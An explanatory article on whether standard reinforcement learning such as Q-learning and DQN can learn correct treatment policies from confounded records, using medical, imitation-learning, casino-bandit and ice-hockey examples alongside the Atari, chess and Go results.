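# Standard Reinforcement Learning on Problems with Hidden Variables, Chance Outcomes and Complex Causal Structure

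## What reinforcement learning assumes, and how games meet the assumptions

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its later choices to increase its total reward. No one gives it the correct answers. The idea is decades old and became famous through games. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that AlphaGo met positions in that match that had never come up in its training, and still played moves at least as good as any human expert's.

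Medicine can seem a natural next application for RL because treatment, like a game, can involve a series of decisions in which each changes the next. Sontag's MIT lecture slides, *Causal Inference and Predicting Counterfactuals II* (2019), describe a patient with sepsis, a complication of infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Doctors must decide whether to put the patient on a ventilator, then whether to sedate them because the ventilator is uncomfortable, then whether to raise their blood pressure because the sedation may have lowered it. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* lists ventilation, sepsis and schizophrenia among the problems for which researchers have proposed RL.

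But a hospital can't let a program practise on a million patients, so the program has to learn from records. Suppose the records show that patients who received a strong blood-pressure drug died more often than patients who did not. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have kept it for patients who were already dying. In the second case, a program that attributed the extra deaths to the drug would advise withholding it from those who most need it. The program could make this mistake with the same learning rule that masters a video game. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that AI systems can replicate bad practice if people use them improperly. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether acting in the world or a better algorithm would prevent it.

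### States, actions, rewards and values

The *state*, s, is the situation in which the agent chooses. The *action*, a, is what it does, and the *reward*, r, is the number it then receives. A *policy*, π, is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. In Sontag's version of the ventilator problem, the state includes the patient's demographics, physiological measurements, ventilator settings, level of consciousness and sedative dose. The actions are to insert or remove the breathing tube and to set the sedatives. The reward is the sum of a term for vital signs and terms for being on and off the ventilator.

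A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem in which the observed state holds everything relevant to what happens next. Once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction:

P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here P stands for probability, the subscript t counts time steps, and the bar means "given".

In chess, the state must include more than the current arrangement of the pieces. The arrangement doesn't show whether the king has already moved, which rules out castling, or how often the same position has occurred, which matters because a third occurrence makes a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, therefore gave their program the castling rights, the repetition count and the number of moves without progress, along with the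 pieces.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most methods count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The discounted sum of future rewards is the *return*, and the *value* of a policy is the return it yields on average. It helps to have a value for single actions too. Q∗(s, a) denotes the highest average return that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on an identity that Q∗ obeys, the *Bellman equation*:

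Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) | s, a ]

In this equation, s′ is the next state, a′ is any action available there, "max" selects the best of those actions, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. An agent that knew Q∗ could act optimally by choosing the highest-valued action in each state. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* call this the fundamental theorem of MDPs and add that there is no need to search through more complicated policies that also depend on the past.

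Nobody hands the agent Q∗, so it has to estimate it. *Q-learning* does this one step at a time. After each action the agent has a record of four items (s, a, r, s′), and it revises its current estimate Q:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence in the square brackets moves the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 0.50, the action brings no immediate reward, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.80, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The term in brackets is then 0.72, and the estimate rises to 0.522. In an MDP small enough for a table of Q values, the estimates converge to Q∗ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

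The update does not depend on who chose the action or why. The same is true of the neural-network version, the deep Q-network (DQN), and of basic *actor-critic* methods, which train one function to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are. The term *standard reinforcement learning* covers methods like these when used without an explicit model of cause and effect.

### Hidden states and hidden causes

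In many decision problems, part of the state is hidden from the agent. These problems are called *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs). A driver in fog, for example, has to act without seeing the road beyond the next twenty metres. The agent can compensate by remembering its last few observations, which often reveal what the latest one leaves out. It can also keep a running set of probabilities for the hidden part, called a belief state, and use them to choose its actions.

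Hidden variables create a different problem when the learner must estimate the effects of its actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use visits to the doctor to explain the difference between seeing and doing. People who visit a doctor are often ill, so P(illness | visit) is high. Sending a healthy person to the doctor doesn't make them ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) is no higher than the general rate of illness. The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means imposing action a. The *causal effect* of a is what follows when somebody imposes it, not what is observed when a happened to be chosen.

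In the doctor example, the mistake is to reverse cause and effect, since the illness causes the visit. This is mostly not a problem with RL data, because they are time-stamped and a reward can't cause an earlier action. A *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, is harder to exclude, and it biases estimates when the learner does not observe it. In *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020) imagine a multivitamin that does nothing and a meditation app that lowers cortisol, a stress hormone, by one unit on average. Everyone who has the app also takes the vitamin, perhaps because the app advertises it.

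In an invented example, 50 of 100 people have the app, all of whom take the vitamin, and 10 of the others take it too. Because 50 of the 60 vitamin takers have the app, their cortisol averages about 0.83 units below that of the 40 people who take no vitamin. Under do(vitamin), all 100 people take the vitamin, and their average is 0.5 units below the level without the app. The average is the same if all 100 give the vitamin up, so its causal effect is zero. The 0.83 difference still helps predict a stranger's cortisol from their vitamin habit, so a learner that only checks its predictions against more data of the same kind will never detect the bias. Randomising who takes the vitamin would expose it, because vitamin use would no longer depend on who has the app.

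Whether confounding can occur depends partly on where the data come from. In *online learning*, the agent learns while acting in the environment. In *offline learning*, it learns from a fixed record of past decisions. Schulte and Poupart borrow an example in which the record consists of recordings of human driving. The recordings include the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail lights that the drivers were reacting to. The policy that produced the data, here the drivers' own habits, is called the *behaviour policy*.

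A separate distinction is whether the agent is learning about the policy it follows or a different one. A commuter who times her usual drive to work to find out how long it takes is learning *on-policy*. If she takes random detours on some mornings and uses all the trips to estimate how long the best route would take, she is learning *off-policy*, about one policy from data produced by another. Q-learning is off-policy even when it runs online, because the agent makes some random moves while estimating the value of the best ones. A program that looks for better treatments in old hospital charts is both offline and off-policy. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well a policy would do from data gathered under a different one. Bannon and colleagues argue that this is the same problem as estimating treatment effects in causal inference.

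### How programs learned Atari, chess and Go

Before 2013, most successful RL programs that worked from images or speech relied on features that engineers had picked by hand. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind combined Q-learning with a neural network that took in the screen of an Atari 2600 console. The network computes the Q values because there are too many possible screens to store them in a table. It takes four recent frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q value for each joystick action. Training shifts the output for the chosen action towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the bracket from the update above.

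Consecutive frames look almost alike, which tends to make learning unstable. DQN therefore stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Every action was random at the start of training. The share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames and then stayed there.

After 10 million frames of training per game, DQN did better than a human expert on three of the seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried. In Breakout it averaged 168 points against the human's 31. In Seaquest it scored 1,705 against 28,010, which they attributed to the game's need for a long-term strategy. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that in a larger study two years later, DQN outperformed earlier methods on 43 of 49 games and passed 75 per cent of a professional tester's level on more than half. The textbook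 *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that by 2020 researchers had succeeded on 57 Atari games, using a higher-level controller that directed the learning in each.

Silver and colleagues' program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Before each move, the program simulates 800 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much. The number of visits to each move gives a better set of probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules determine the outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)² and moves p closer to π. The improved network then plays the next games.

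AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor. Silver and colleagues stress that they gave it no human games or strategic advice. They did give it perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could always correctly work out the position that would follow each move.

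### What the games supplied, and what a hospital has instead

Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018), said Go may be "the hardest easy problem". It has an immense number of possible continuations, but it is fully observable, free of chance, quick to simulate and easy to score. The article is an opinion piece arguing against learning from scratch, but researchers who view RL more favourably describe the conditions that suit it in much the same way. Whittlestone and colleagues list a well-defined environment, a clear reward that the agent can't easily game, quick and plentiful feedback, and a lot of computing power. For games, Sontag lists full observability, a history that doesn't matter once the present state is known, unlimited exploration through simulation, and outcomes without noise.

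Unlike poker, Go and chess hide nothing from the player, but Atari games hide some information. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that the Atari task is partially observed, since a single frame of Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction. Four consecutive frames recover most of the missing information. Full visibility also made offline data safer to learn from. Schulte and Poupart note that the original AlphaGo began training on a record of games by Go masters, who could not act on any information about the position that the program lacked.

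The simulator in a game is also the real task. A program that wins on the emulator has won at Atari, so the result can't be undermined by errors in simulating the task. Practice also does no harm. According to Bannon and colleagues, the only consequence of a mistake in game-playing RL is more computation. An agent can lose a million games and start again, and it can test moves that no sensible player would make.

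Finally, a game's score is the goal itself. A chess program is meant to win, and a reward of +1 for winning captures that. Atari is a slight exception, because Mnih and colleagues changed every gain in score to +1 and every loss to −1 during training, so the agent couldn't distinguish large gains from small ones. They still evaluated the agent on the real scores.

| | Go, chess and Atari | Treating patients |
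|---|---|---|
| Relevant state | On the board, or nearly all of it in four frames | Partly in the chart; some of what the doctor noticed, and some of the illness itself, is missing |
| Source of experience | A simulator that is the task itself | Records of past patients; no faithful simulator of a sick person |
| Cost of a bad trial | Computing time | Injury or death |
| Amount and range of data | Tens of millions of games; any legal move is open to trial | A limited number of patients; few or no examples of treatments that doctors avoid |
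| Who chose the actions | Usually the agent itself | Doctors, for reasons that the record may omit |
| Measure of success | The final result or the score | A stand-in, such as a score for organ failure, or survival after 90 days |
| Role of chance | None in Go and chess, little in Atari | Similar patients can respond differently to the same treatment |

Some of the entries on the right hold more firmly than others. Clinical trials routinely assign treatments to patients at random, but a hospital can't let an untrained agent explore freely. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) says only that exploration there is "not always feasible or safe". Most researchers don't attempt it, and *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) describes learning from historical data alone as common practice in healthcare.

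Learning from such data requires two assumptions that a game-playing agent satisfies automatically. Sontag states them for treatments over time. One is that there are no hidden confounders, meaning that, given a patient's recorded history, the choice of treatment carries no further information about how the patient would fare under each option. An agent that picks its own moves from the screen, with some at random, meets this condition by construction. Doctors violate it when they react to something outside the chart, and *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) warns that the resulting records can be uninformative or even misleading about what a policy would cause.

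The other assumption is that every action has some chance of occurring after every history. DQN met this assumption by choosing one action in ten at random. In an intensive care unit, the staff may treat every patient with dangerously low blood pressure, and the records then contain no data for estimating what would have happened without treatment. A Q-learning program will still produce a number for leaving such a patient untreated, because its table or network has an entry for every action.

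## The case that standard reinforcement learning misreads confounded data

Critics in causal inference argue that confounding can cause a Q-learning program to make serious errors even when the records contain thousands of examples of every treatment. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, a computer scientist at Columbia University, have developed this criticism furthest.

### The ladder of causation

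Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, also called the ladder of causation. The lowest level is *association*, P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. A shop can establish from its sales data alone that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second level is *intervention*, P(y | do(x)). Sales from earlier periods of high prices may mislead the shop about what will happen if it doubles a price, because market conditions were different then. The top level is *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Pearl's example is what Joe, who had only two years of college, would earn now if he had finished.

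Information from one level can't by itself answer a question from a higher one. A randomised trial can show that aspirin relieves headaches on average, but not whether it ended one particular headache, because nobody can rerun that headache without the pill. Pearl makes the same point one level down, where passive observations alone can't reveal the effect of an intervention, "regardless of how big the data".

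The word "alone" matters because Pearl's own method extracts causal effects from records by adding assumptions about what causes what. The assumptions describe a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its causes and from unobserved influences. In a hospital, one equation might set the treatment from the doctor's impression of the patient, and another might set survival from the treatment and the illness. Imposing a treatment a, or do(a), means replacing the first equation with the constant a and leaving the second unchanged. In *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning (CRL)*, Bareinboim (2020) presents a theorem he proved with colleagues, which states that for almost every such model, data from one level do not determine the answers at the next level.

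Bareinboim's slides place reinforcement learning on the second rung of the causal ladder, since an agent that acts collects interventional data, and they list robustness to unobserved confounders as an advantage of online learning. He objects to how off-policy methods treat recorded data. These methods assume that the data come from experiments by another agent, which randomised the same variables and saw the same information as the learner. Hospital records instead contain doctors' decisions, but the Q-learning update treats both kinds of data alike.

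### A hospital that doesn't record severity

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of an illness and half have a mild form, but the records omit severity. A drug raises survival from 90 to 95 per cent among mild patients and from 40 to 60 per cent among severe ones. The doctors can see who is severely ill, and they give the drug to 90 per cent of severe patients and 10 per cent of mild ones. The results for 10,000 patients are as follows.

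| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 475 of 500 survive | 2,700 of 4,500 survive | 3,175 of 5,000 survive (0.635) |
| Did not receive it | 4,050 of 4,500 survive | 200 of 500 survive | 4,250 of 5,000 survive (0.85) |

The drug helps both groups, but the records contain only the last column, where it appears to reduce survival. A Q-learning program that receives a reward of 1 for each survivor moves its estimate of each action's value towards the average reward among the patients who received that action. It ends with a value of 0.635 for giving the drug and 0.85 for withholding it. It therefore withholds the drug from everyone and predicts that 85 per cent will survive.

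When the hospital adopts the policy, survival is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. Under the doctors it was 0.7425, and if everyone received the drug it would be 0.775. The program predicted 1,075 more survivors per 10,000 patients than under the doctors, but the policy resulted in 925 fewer. A *disappointment* is a predicted gain that vanishes when the policy is tested. An *enacted bad policy* is a learned policy that people put into use and that does worse than the practice it replaced. A hospital that tried this policy on a small group first might have only the disappointment.

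The error comes entirely from the weights that the program gives to the two kinds of patient:

P(survival | drug) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635

P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

The first line uses the share of severe cases among patients who got the drug, and the second uses their share among all patients. If the hospital had recorded severity, an analyst could calculate the second line directly. Q-learning would also get the right answer without any change to its update rule, because severity would be part of the state and the program would learn separate values for mild and severe patients.

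Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. With 10,000 patients, the difference between the two survival rates in the records is −21.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. With a million patients, the margin shrinks to about 0.17 points, but the difference stays at −21.5. The drug's true effect is +12.5 points.

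A cleverer program couldn't find the error in the same data either. Imagine a second hospital where all patients are equally ill, the doctors decide by tossing a coin, and the drug really does cut survival from 0.85 to 0.635. Its records would have the same pattern as those of the first hospital. Withholding the drug would save lives in the second hospital but cause more deaths in the first, so no method that uses only the records can recommend the right treatment in both. Someone has to say whether the doctors were reacting to something that wasn't recorded. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024) reject the idea that more data, memory and computation would eventually solve every decision problem, and this example is the clearest support for their view.

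The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is, as it did with the multivitamin. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) describe doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who are better nourished and would have recovered anyway. A hospital therefore can't guard against this bias by assuming that its records understate the benefits of treatment.

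The harm depends on how strongly the hidden variable influences the doctors' choices. If the doctors in the example had treated 60 per cent of severe patients and 40 per cent of mild ones, the records would show survival of 0.74 with the drug and 0.70 without it. The program would underestimate the drug's benefit but still choose correctly. If the two treatment rates always sum to 100 per cent, the program wrongly ranks the drug below no treatment once the doctors treat more than about 65 per cent of severe patients. The critics have proved that records can mislead a learner this badly, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

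### Treatments that alter later confounders

Real treatment usually involves more than one decision, and earlier treatment can change the factors that guide later treatment. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV. Before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only when a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, had dropped below a threshold. Treatment then raised the count, and both affected the patient's health.

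An analyst who ignores the count will compare sicker patients with healthier ones. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why the usual remedy, comparing patients with the same count, fails. An early dose helps partly by raising the later count, and comparing patients with equal counts leaves that part of the benefit out of the estimate. The comparison can also create a false association, known as collider bias. If a treated patient and an untreated patient both have a low count, the treated one probably had a worse illness to begin with, since the drug should have raised the count.

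Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, offered a solution, now called the g-formula. With a first treatment a₀, a count l measured afterwards and a second treatment a₁, it reads:

E[Y under a₀, a₁] = Σₗ E[Y | a₀, l, a₁] P(l | a₀)

Here Y is the outcome and Σₗ means the sum over possible counts. The analyst first works out how the first treatment changes the mix of counts, then applies the average outcome for each count under the second treatment. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* gives the longer version, where doctors also take measurements before the first treatment and after the second.

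Suppose half of a group of patients, chosen at random, get a first dose. It leaves 80 per cent of them with a high count, against 40 per cent of the others. Doctors then give a second dose to 10 per cent of patients with high counts and 90 per cent of those with low counts. Survival follows the rates in the hospital example, with a high count replacing mild illness and a low count replacing severe illness. In the records, 71 per cent of patients who got both doses survive, against 83 per cent of those who got neither. The g-formula gives the true survival rates, which are 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88 for two doses and 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60 for none. An analyst who held the count fixed would conclude that the first dose does nothing, although on its own it raises survival from 0.60 to 0.80.

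The difference can be just as large in real data. *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, a set of slides by Sterne, reports mortality figures for zidovudine, an early HIV drug. In the raw data, patients on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Standard adjustment for the initial CD4 count and other variables reduced the ratio to 2.3, so the drug still appeared harmful. A marginal structural model reduced it to 0.7, which suggests a benefit, though the confidence interval reached 1.0. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) introduced these models, which weight each patient by the inverse probability of the treatment that patient received. The weighting makes the treated and untreated groups comparable in their recorded confounders. Sterne says that HIV studies recorded the confounders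 very well.

The problem Robins identified with ordinary adjustment doesn't arise in Q-learning if the count is part of the state, because the Bellman equation, like the g-formula, averages over the states that follow each action. In the two-dose example, Q-learning values the first dose at 0.88 and correctly recommends both doses. But Q-learning and the g-formula both still need the assumption of no hidden confounders.

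If the records omit the count, Q-learning errs at both steps. A second dose looks harmful because doctors gave it mainly to patients with low counts, so the program recommends the first dose alone. It predicts survival of 0.89, higher than any policy could achieve, but its recommendation achieves only 0.80. The mistake about the second dose also inflates the estimated value of the first, because Q-learning calculates each step's value from the value of the next. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, warn of "arbitrarily large errors" when analysts evaluate policies from records that omit part of the state. According to *Off-policy confidence interval estimation with confounded Markov decision process*, most existing work on such evaluations assumes no unmeasured confounders.

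### Copying an expert's brake light

Causal errors can also occur when the record leaves nothing out. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw, without rewards. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given the view of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other is given only the windscreen. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it doesn't need to learn that drivers brake for pedestrians. When this network drives, it fails to start braking because the light stays off until the brakes are applied.

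De Haan and colleagues used the brake light as an illustration but tested the idea on simpler tasks, training networks to play three Atari games and to control a simulated car and a one-legged robot. Some of the networks also received the expert's previous action as input, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. Experts often repeat their last action, so this made the next action easier to predict. In Pong, the networks with the extra information predicted the expert's moves on new recordings more accurately than the others, but they scored lower when they played. Across the tasks, they either needed many more demonstrations to match the other networks or never matched them.

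*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues inserted the misleading signal by hand. They also discuss more natural evidence from Wang and others, who compared two driving networks in the video game GTA V, only one of which saw the car's past path. That network predicted the expert's driving better, but it covered only 145 units of distance while the other covered 269, and it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with the other's 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between trials. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the same general pattern, in which a policy has low error on recordings but performs poorly once it is in control.

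This happens because the imitator's own actions change what it sees. The brake light and the pedestrian appear together while the expert drives, but not reliably once the imitator drives, and only the pedestrian is a reason to brake. De Haan and colleagues fix the problem by training a policy for each possible set of relevant inputs, letting the program act on some of these policies, and using the rewards to work out which inputs matter. In the car and robot tasks, this identified the right inputs after tens of attempts.

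This argument therefore applies to learning from recordings, and mainly to imitation. An agent that learned by trial and error and lost reward for every crash would have a reason to stop waiting for the light. The argument still matters for reinforcement learning because some systems begin by imitating people, as the original AlphaGo did.

### The greedy casino

The hospital example, the missing CD4 count and the brake light all depend on data that somebody else produced. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl extend the criticism to learners that run their own experiments. They use a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines.

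A casino installs two new machines. At any moment a gambler is equally likely to be drunk or sober, and the machines' lights are equally likely to be blinking or not. These two facts determine which machine the gambler is drawn to, although the gambler doesn't realise it. The machines can detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chance of winning as follows.

| Gambler and lights | Gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning there | Chance on the other machine |
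|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30 per cent, so state inspectors pay random gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine, and these gamblers win exactly 30 per cent of the time on both. The casino passes the inspection, although customers who choose their own machine win at half the legal minimum rate.

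A standard bandit algorithm is in the same position as the inspectors. It correctly learns from its experiments that each machine pays out 30 per cent of the time when somebody imposes the choice, so it has no reason to prefer either and does no better than choosing at random. Yet a gambler could win 45 per cent of the time by noticing which machine attracts him and playing the other one, because his inclination contains information about the drunkenness and the lights that randomising discards.

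Bareinboim and colleagues tested this in simulations of 1,000 plays. They measured *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not making the best choice at each play. Standard Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, had an average regret of 150.47. When the algorithm also received the gambler's inclination as ordinary context, regret fell to 11.03. A third version, which also used records of gamblers' past results to estimate the payoff from following an inclination, reduced it to 0.94.

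In a second set of payouts, gamblers who choose for themselves win 40 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 15 per cent on machine 2, but under random assignment the rates are 35 and 37.5 per cent. An agent that treated records of the gamblers' own choices as experimental results would start with a strong preference for machine 1, which is slightly worse under random assignment. The best strategy is again to play against one's inclination, which wins 45 per cent of the time.

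Both figures of 30 per cent in the casino example are correct, so the example doesn't show that experimenting gives a false estimate of a causal effect. The agent fails to find the best policy because it can't see a useful variable, and most of the improvement in the first simulation came from letting it see one. Bareinboim and colleagues reply that choosing which variables to add isn't routine, because some introduce bias and identifying those requires knowledge of the causes. Their remedy also needs a person whose inclination the algorithm can observe, so it could suit a program that advises doctors, who have a first impression of each patient, better than one that acts alone.

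### When the state changes too

*Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) extends the casino example to problems where each action also affects the next state. A doctor sees a patient regularly, measures whether a hormone level is low or high, and decides whether to give a drug. The patient's mood and wealth affect both the decision and the patient's health, but nobody records them. In the main simulation, the doctor's instinct is always wrong. When the hormone level is low, for example, the chance of a healthy result averages 0.25 if the doctor follows instinct, 0.55 if the doctor always gives or always withholds the drug, and 0.85 if the doctor acts against instinct.

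Standard algorithms that learned by treating simulated patients did about as well as random treatment. As in the casino, the solution was to enlarge the state without changing the learning algorithm. When Zhang and Bareinboim added the doctor's inclination to the state, one algorithm's total reward rose from 13,278 to 20,335, and to 20,574 when it could also use past records. They prove that the best policy with access to the inclination is never worse than the best policy without it, which would be true of any extra information, and that the two are equal if there are no unobserved confounders.

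The result is more worrying in another simulation, where the doctor's instinct is always right. The standard algorithms discard that instinct, so they still do no better than chance. When the hormone level is low, replacing this doctor with a learned policy would cut the probability of a healthy result from 0.85 to 0.55, even though the program had experimented freely and estimated every effect correctly.

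Both simulations redraw the patient's mood and wealth at every visit, so a patient can be rich one month and poor the next. This keeps the problem an MDP, since past visits contain no clues about the present values of the hidden variables. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation* (2022) argues that hidden variables in medicine, such as socio-economic status, are almost always highly persistent. A persistent trait would turn the problem into a POMDP, because an agent that remembered how a patient had responded to earlier treatment could begin to infer the trait.

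## The case that an agent which acts for itself learns causes anyway

Unlike a program that learns from doctors' records, an agent that chooses its own actions has access to everything those choices depended on. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, use this fact to defend standard reinforcement learning formally. They ask whether the learner, using only what it can observe, could itself carry out the policy that produced the data. If so, ordinary conditional probabilities are also causal effects, and the learner can estimate expected rewards in the usual way.

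### When seeing is as good as doing

Schulte and Poupart call such a policy *executable*. The word refers to information, not skill. Suppose the state at time t has a part that the learner observes, oₜ, and a hidden part, zₜ. A policy is executable if the hidden part makes no difference to the choice of action once the observed history is given:

π(aₜ | zₜ, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) = π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

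The doctors' policy in the hospital example fails this test, because it depended on the unrecorded severity of the illness.

The defence rests on a lemma in Schulte and Poupart's 2024 version of the paper. If the observed variables X include every direct cause of the action A, then for any outcome Y:

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

A causal model gives the probability of any combination of values as a product with one factor for each variable. Each factor is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. Imposing an action deletes the action's factor and leaves the others alone. Once X is fixed, the action's factor is a constant that cancels out of the conditional probability, so deleting it does not change that probability.

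The cancellation works only if the factor is above zero. So although the lemma rules out confounding, the agent still has to explore to get the experience it lacks.

The lemma requires little else. The learner doesn't need to know the causal model or which of the variables it observes cause its actions. It can also ignore hidden influences that affect only the action, such as the random number that makes an agent explore, because they aren't common causes of the action and the outcome.

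### The athlete and the coach

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the condition with a simple model of ice hockey. A player and a goalkeeper are each equally likely to be healthy or injured, and the player is equally likely to be near the goal or far from it. The player shoots only when he is healthy and near the goal. He scores only if he shoots while healthy and near the goal and the goalkeeper is injured.

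The athlete knows whether he is injured, but a coach who studies the match data doesn't, so they reach different estimates of how likely a shot from near the goal is to score.

| | Chance of scoring when the player chose to shoot | Chance of scoring when somebody makes him shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete, who knows that he is healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coach, who doesn't know the player's health | 1/2 | 1/4 |

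When the coach sees the player shoot, the player must be healthy, so only the goalkeeper's condition is in doubt. The chance of scoring is half as high when the coach orders the shot, because the player may then be injured.

In the slides for a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Schulte and Poupart turn this into a story about the coach of the Vancouver Canucks. He notices that the Edmonton Oilers score on half their shots from near the goal, so he tells his players to shoot whenever they get close. They score on a quarter of these shots, and he wrongly concludes that his players are worse than the Oilers.

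The coach is disappointed, but his policy isn't a bad one in this model. A player who shoots only when healthy scores from half of the near positions in which he is healthy and from none of the others, which is a quarter overall. A player who always shoots near the goal also scores from a quarter of them, because his extra shots all miss. In a real match, an injured player could pass to a healthy teammate, so the coach's order would lead to fewer goals.

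The error also spreads when the coach evaluates longer sequences of play. Suppose he considers a rule of shooting half the time when near the goal. After a shot the team loses possession, and after each decision not to shoot it has an even chance of staying near the goal. If V is the expected number of goals from a near position, the coach's observed success rate gives

V = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ × V, so V = 1/3.

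With the causal success rate of 1/4, the first term is only 1/8 and V is 1/6, so the coach expects twice as many goals as the rule would produce.

### Which kinds of learning meet the condition

Online learning satisfies the condition because the agent carries out the behaviour policy itself. This includes off-policy methods such as Q-learning. In DQN, for example, the exploration policy and the policy being learned take the same screen as input. Offline learning can also satisfy the condition if the record leaves nothing out, as with the games of the Go masters.

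| Setting | Could the learner execute the behaviour policy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy learning | Yes | The learner evaluates the policy that it follows |
| Online learning, including off-policy methods | Yes | The learner runs the behaviour policy on its own observations |
| Offline learning with a fully visible state | Yes | The demonstrators had no extra information |
| Offline, off-policy learning with a partly hidden state | Not if the behaviour policy used the hidden part | The learner lacks some of the reasons for the recorded actions |
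| Imitating a better-informed demonstrator | No | The demonstrator reacts to things that the imitator can't see |

This makes the disagreement with the critics narrower than it first appears. Bareinboim and colleagues also classify tasks by how the agent interacts with its environment, so both sides agree that the source of the data matters. Schulte and Poupart accept the critics' case when an agent learns offline from incomplete records. They also see some uses for causal models online, such as identifying variables the learner can safely ignore. But they deny that an online learner needs a causal model to avoid confounding.

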